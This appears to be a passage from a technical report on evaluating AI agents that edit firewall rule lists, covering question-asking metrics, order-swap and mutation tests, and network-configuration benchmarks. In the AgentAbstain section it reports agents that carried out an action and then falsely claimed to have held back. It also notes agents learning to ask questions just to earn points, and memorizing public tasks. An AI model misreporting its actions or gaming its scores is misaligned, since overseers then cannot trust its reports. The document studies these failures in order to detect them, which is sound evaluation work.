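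- **Correct result:** the share of tasks in which the final list treats every packet as intended.
- **Collateral change:** the share of tasks in which the edit changed the treatment of a packet that the intent leaves alone.
- **Number of questions:** the average per task, which matters because each one takes up the user's time.

A single score isn't enough to show whether an agent handles precedence correctly. Suppose we test agents on 100 ambiguous tasks and 100 clear ones. Each ambiguous task has two possible behaviours, and the user wants each of them half the time. All the agents correctly follow clear instructions and the user's answers to their questions, and they choose the higher position when they have to guess. The selective agent asks one question in each of 90 ambiguous tasks and 10 clear ones.

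| Score | Always asks | Never asks | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in ambiguous tasks | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Didn't ask in clear tasks | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Questions that were needed | 50% | No questions | 90% |
| Correct result | 100% | 75% | 97.5% |
| Collateral change | 0% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Total questions | 200 | 0 | 100 |

An agent that always asks gets the best results, and one that never asks looks perfect on the clear tasks. If the agent that never asks chose the lower position instead, it would cause no collateral changes in these tasks, but a quarter of its edits would be wrong because they did too little.

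As with CIGAsk, the share of the agent's questions that were needed depends on the mix of tasks. If only 5% of tasks were ambiguous, the selective agent's share would fall from 90% to 32%. A report should therefore include how often the agent asked in clear tasks.

Trinh and colleagues combine two rates into a score called Ask-F1. If P is the share of questions that were relevant and R is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, then

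Ask-F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. For the agents in the table, the formula gives the selective agent 90% but still gives the agent that always asks 67%.

Scoring matched tasks together is stricter. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task in which an agent should act with a nearly identical one in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. With the three versions of the SSH task, an agent that asks at random could pass all three at most about 15% of the time (4/27).

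### How many tasks are enough

If an agent handles 90 of 100 tasks correctly, its true success rate is probably between about 83% and 94% (a 95% confidence interval). If it makes no harmful edits in 100 tasks, its true rate of harmful edits could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n bound from the mail replay. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 edits a day would make about six harmful ones daily.

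These figures assume that the tasks are independent. A hundred variations on ten rule lists provide less information than a hundred different lists, because an agent that misreads one list will probably fail most of the variations on it. Repeating a task shows how consistent the agent is on that task, but not how it would do on others.

An evaluator comparing two agents should give both the same tasks and look at those that only one of them got right. If there are 20 such tasks out of 100, and agent A got 14 of them right and agent B got six, A leads by eight percentage points. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to six about 12% of the time, so A's lead could easily be luck.

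### Changing the order and the precedence rule

Some faults show up only when the same agent sees two related lists.

**A swap that shouldn't matter.** The tester swaps two neighbouring rules that don't overlap, such as rule 2, which permits web traffic to 10.0.5.0/24, and a rule that permits mail to 10.0.9.0/24. The agent should ask the same questions about N as before and produce a list that behaves the same way.

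For this test, N must conflict with at most one of the two rules. Rules 3 and 4 don't qualify because N conflicts with both. They both deny traffic, so swapping them changes nothing in the original list. But after the swap, N would have to go above "deny everything" to have any effect, which would also put it above the rule that protects the databases. The agent would need an extra rule to keep SSH to the databases closed, so the correct edit would be different.

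Swapping rules 2 and 3 should change the agent's answer, because they conflict over web connections to the databases. Suppose the agent is asked to "let everyone outside the blocked range reach the databases over the web". The original order already allows this, so the agent should say so and leave the list alone. After the swap, those connections are blocked, and the agent has to add a permit between rule 1 and rule 3. An agent that gives the same answer both times isn't taking order into account.

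If the tester reverses the list and tells the agent that the last match wins, every packet gets the same treatment as before. To open only the ordinary servers, the agent now has to put rule N second from the top, just below "deny everything". An agent that assumes the first match wins would probably put it at the top, where it has no effect.

The tester can also keep the original order and switch to a system in which deny rules override permits. N then can't open SSH wherever the agent puts it, so the agent has to change the existing rules or explain why it can't fulfil the request.

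### Planting faults in a correct list

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is by making small changes to something correct and counting how many of the changes the tests detect. *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) applies this method to access control policies. Its framework generates altered versions of a policy, called mutants, identifies those that behave just like the original, and determines which of the others the tests catch.

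The same method can evaluate the three SSH tests that the agent saved with the user's answers. The tests cover the blocked range, one database host and an ordinary login. The correct order is 1, 2, 3, N, 4. Deleting each rule in turn and swapping each pair of neighbours produces nine mutants.

| Change | Effect | Do the SSH tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete rule 1 | The blocked range gets in | Yes |
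| Delete rule 2 | Web access stops | No |
| Delete rule 3 | SSH to the databases opens | Yes |
| Delete N | SSH closes | Yes |
| Delete rule 4 | None, because the router's default also denies | Not applicable |
| Swap 1 and 2 | The blocked range can reach the web servers | No |
| Swap 2 and 3 | Web access to the databases stops | No |
| Swap 3 and N | SSH to the databases opens | Yes |
| Swap N and 4 | SSH closes | Yes |

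The mutation score is the number of mutants caught divided by the number that behave differently from the original, here 5/8 or 62.5%. All three missed mutants affect web traffic. Two more tests would catch them: a web connection from an ordinary address to 10.0.5.200 should succeed, and one from 203.0.113.9 to 10.0.5.20 should fail. An evaluation could also ask the agent to write tests for its own edit and use their mutation score as a further measure.

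Other useful changes include reversing a rule's action, widening its address block and, in a policy engine, switching the method that combines rules. The tester can also make such changes to the starting list. For example, if rule 3 permits traffic instead of denying it, the agent has no reason to ask about the databases.

### Benchmarks of asking and holding back

HiL-Bench, by Trinh and colleagues, contains 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators removed or obscured information in each task, leaving three to five gaps per task and 1,131 in total. Of these gaps, 42% are missing values, 36% are ambiguous requirements and 22% are contradictions. The table shows the results for the database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

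| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

In software engineering, the models passed 67% to 85% of tasks when they had full information and at most 9.4% when they had to ask for it. Newer models may do better, but a lack of coding skill can't explain a gap that large.

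Most of the gaps became visible only when the agent explored its environment. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The same is true of rule placement, because the SSH request looks complete until the agent reads the list.

HiL-Bench excludes gaps that an agent could fill by guessing. A rule's placement often allows only two or three possible behaviours, so an agent that guesses will often be right, and a test has to vary the hidden intent to detect guessing. Every HiL-Bench task is also missing something, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents ask when nothing is missing. Some of its contradictions resemble the precedence problem, such as two requirements for web links that conflict unless one takes priority. But these are conflicts between instructions, not between a new rule and an existing list.

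AgentAbstain, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, includes clear tasks. The two tasks in each of its 263 pairs differ in one detail of the request, the environment or the available tools. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back in only 59.1% of those that didn't. In the category for ambiguous actions, the best result was 53.3%.

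The models refused about as often when an action would change something (63.0% of cases) as when they only had to report information (62.0%). When a problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output. An agent could likewise read rule 3 and still put N above it, so a test should record what the agent had read before it made the edit.

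In 115 runs, agents carried out the action and then either claimed to have held back or asked for clarification. A rule-list test should therefore check when the agent first edited the list, as well as its final message. AgentAbstain gives equal credit for a refusal and a request for clarification, and the task ends after either one, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have asked a useful question or used the answer correctly.

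### Benchmarks of network configuration

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) tested four models on five routing-protocol tasks, including one on repairing route filters. GPT-5 did best, fully succeeding in 24% of its runs. The paper reports 25 attempts per model at each task, but 75 runs per model over five tasks is 15 attempts per task, which also fits the reported percentages. Five tasks are too few to show much about network configuration in general.

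One of their measures would be useful for rule lists. After a successful run, they execute the agent's commands again and check that the network still works. An agent that used "delete rule 3" could fail this check, because the second execution would remove whichever rule had moved up into third place.

NetConfArena, by Liu, Xie and colleagues, is broader, with five variations on each of 96 task templates. A task counts as passed only if every check succeeds, so the setting that passed 85% of the tasks passed a higher share of the individual checks, 96.1% on average. The 85% figure is more useful for access rules, since one wrong decision can expose a database. Neither figure covers side effects that the task doesn't prohibit.

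Cornetto measures side effects more thoroughly. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, planted up to eight faults in each of 231 simulated network configurations, some of them in access lists and route maps. Batfish then worked out how each network forwards traffic, so that a program could compare its properties before and after a repair. Let F be the number of broken properties that the repair restored, U the number still broken and G the number that the repair newly broke. The two main scores are

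fix score = F ÷ (F + U + G) and regression rate = G ÷ (F + U + G).

The regression rate measures collateral change. A model can keep it low by fixing almost nothing, just as an agent can avoid unnecessary questions by never asking any. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression rate, 2.0%, but its fix score was only 1.7%. GPT-5.2 had the highest fix score, 57.8%, and fully repaired 25.5% of the networks, with a regression rate of 8.6%.

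In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let models work on the same networks in several steps. When GPT-5 mini could also check its repairs with a verifier, its regression rate fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, but its fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, both measures improved. Agents that edit rule lists may show the same trade-off, so an evaluation should report both what they achieved and what they broke.

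The properties in Cornetto describe which routers can reach which addresses, and by what path. They don't distinguish between ports, so they could miss an edit that opened only SSH to the databases. *RoutingBench* (2026) tests whether agents can list all the paths that traffic takes before and after a configuration change. An agent needs a similar skill to check an edit, but the benchmark supplies the change, so the agent doesn't have to decide where to put a rule.

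| Benchmark | Ambiguous requests | A user who answers | Matched clear tasks | Check for unwanted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Yes | Yes | No | The task's own tests |
| AgentAbstain | Yes | No | Yes | Whether the agent took the action in question |
| NetAgentBench | No | No | No | Only the stated requirements |
| NetConfArena | No | No | No | Only explicit prohibitions |
| Cornetto | No | No | No | All the properties derived from the correct network |

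None of these benchmarks scores ambiguous placement directly. LHAW, the test of incomplete instructions, left out requests with several valid interpretations. The small evaluation of Clarify by Mondal and colleagues comes closest, but it counted questions and included no unambiguous tasks for comparison. A survey by Bilal and colleagues, covering work up to August 2026, found 13 operational systems based on language models in network and IT operations. None had been evaluated on the whole sequence from proposal and independent checking to execution and rollback.

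### What could make the results misleading

#### Users who are too helpful

Simulated users tend to make an agent's job easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with models. The models wrote longer messages, gave more details at the start and complained less than the people did. A prompt that described these differences made one simulator more realistic in some respects but less realistic overall.

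An agent's success rate can also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that it varied by up to nine percentage points between user models. A lead of a few points therefore means little when the agents were tested with different simulated users.

Checks on the simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulators, such as approving broken work or revealing requirements too early. None of the four existing sets of measures detected more than six, and all four missed a simulated user who favoured one agent. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but were designed with the same faults in mind.

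A program that answers in place of a user can't approve a broken list or favour an agent. But it is more reliable than a real person, who may misunderstand the question, not know the answer or contradict an earlier answer, so some tasks should include a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order. For rule lists, these people should include some who run firewalls and some who only request access.

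#### Memorized examples

If the tasks are public, a model may have seen them in training. HiL-Bench keeps 100 of its 300 tasks private, and AgentAbstain comes with a program that generates new ones. NetConfArena varies addresses and other details, which makes memorized commands less useful. Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these changes don't create fundamentally different situations.

An agent could learn that the rule protecting the databases should always win, whatever their addresses. New lists should therefore vary which rules conflict, how many conflict and which one the user wants to win. If an agent does much better on published tasks than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably memorized some of the published tasks.

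#### Asking as a ritual

Agents can also learn to ask questions because asking earns points. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It improved at both asking and completing tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on. But with these rewards, asking raises the expected score whenever a question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That may suit tasks that are each missing several details, but an agent that edits mostly clear rule lists would need a larger penalty.

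The matched clear tasks reveal an agent that asks every time, but not one that asks a good question and then ignores the answer. To detect the second problem, the tester can run the open version of the SSH task with each hidden intent and compare the edits. The agent is ignoring the answer if it asks about the databases each time, hears "yes" in one run and "no" in another, and still puts N in the same place.
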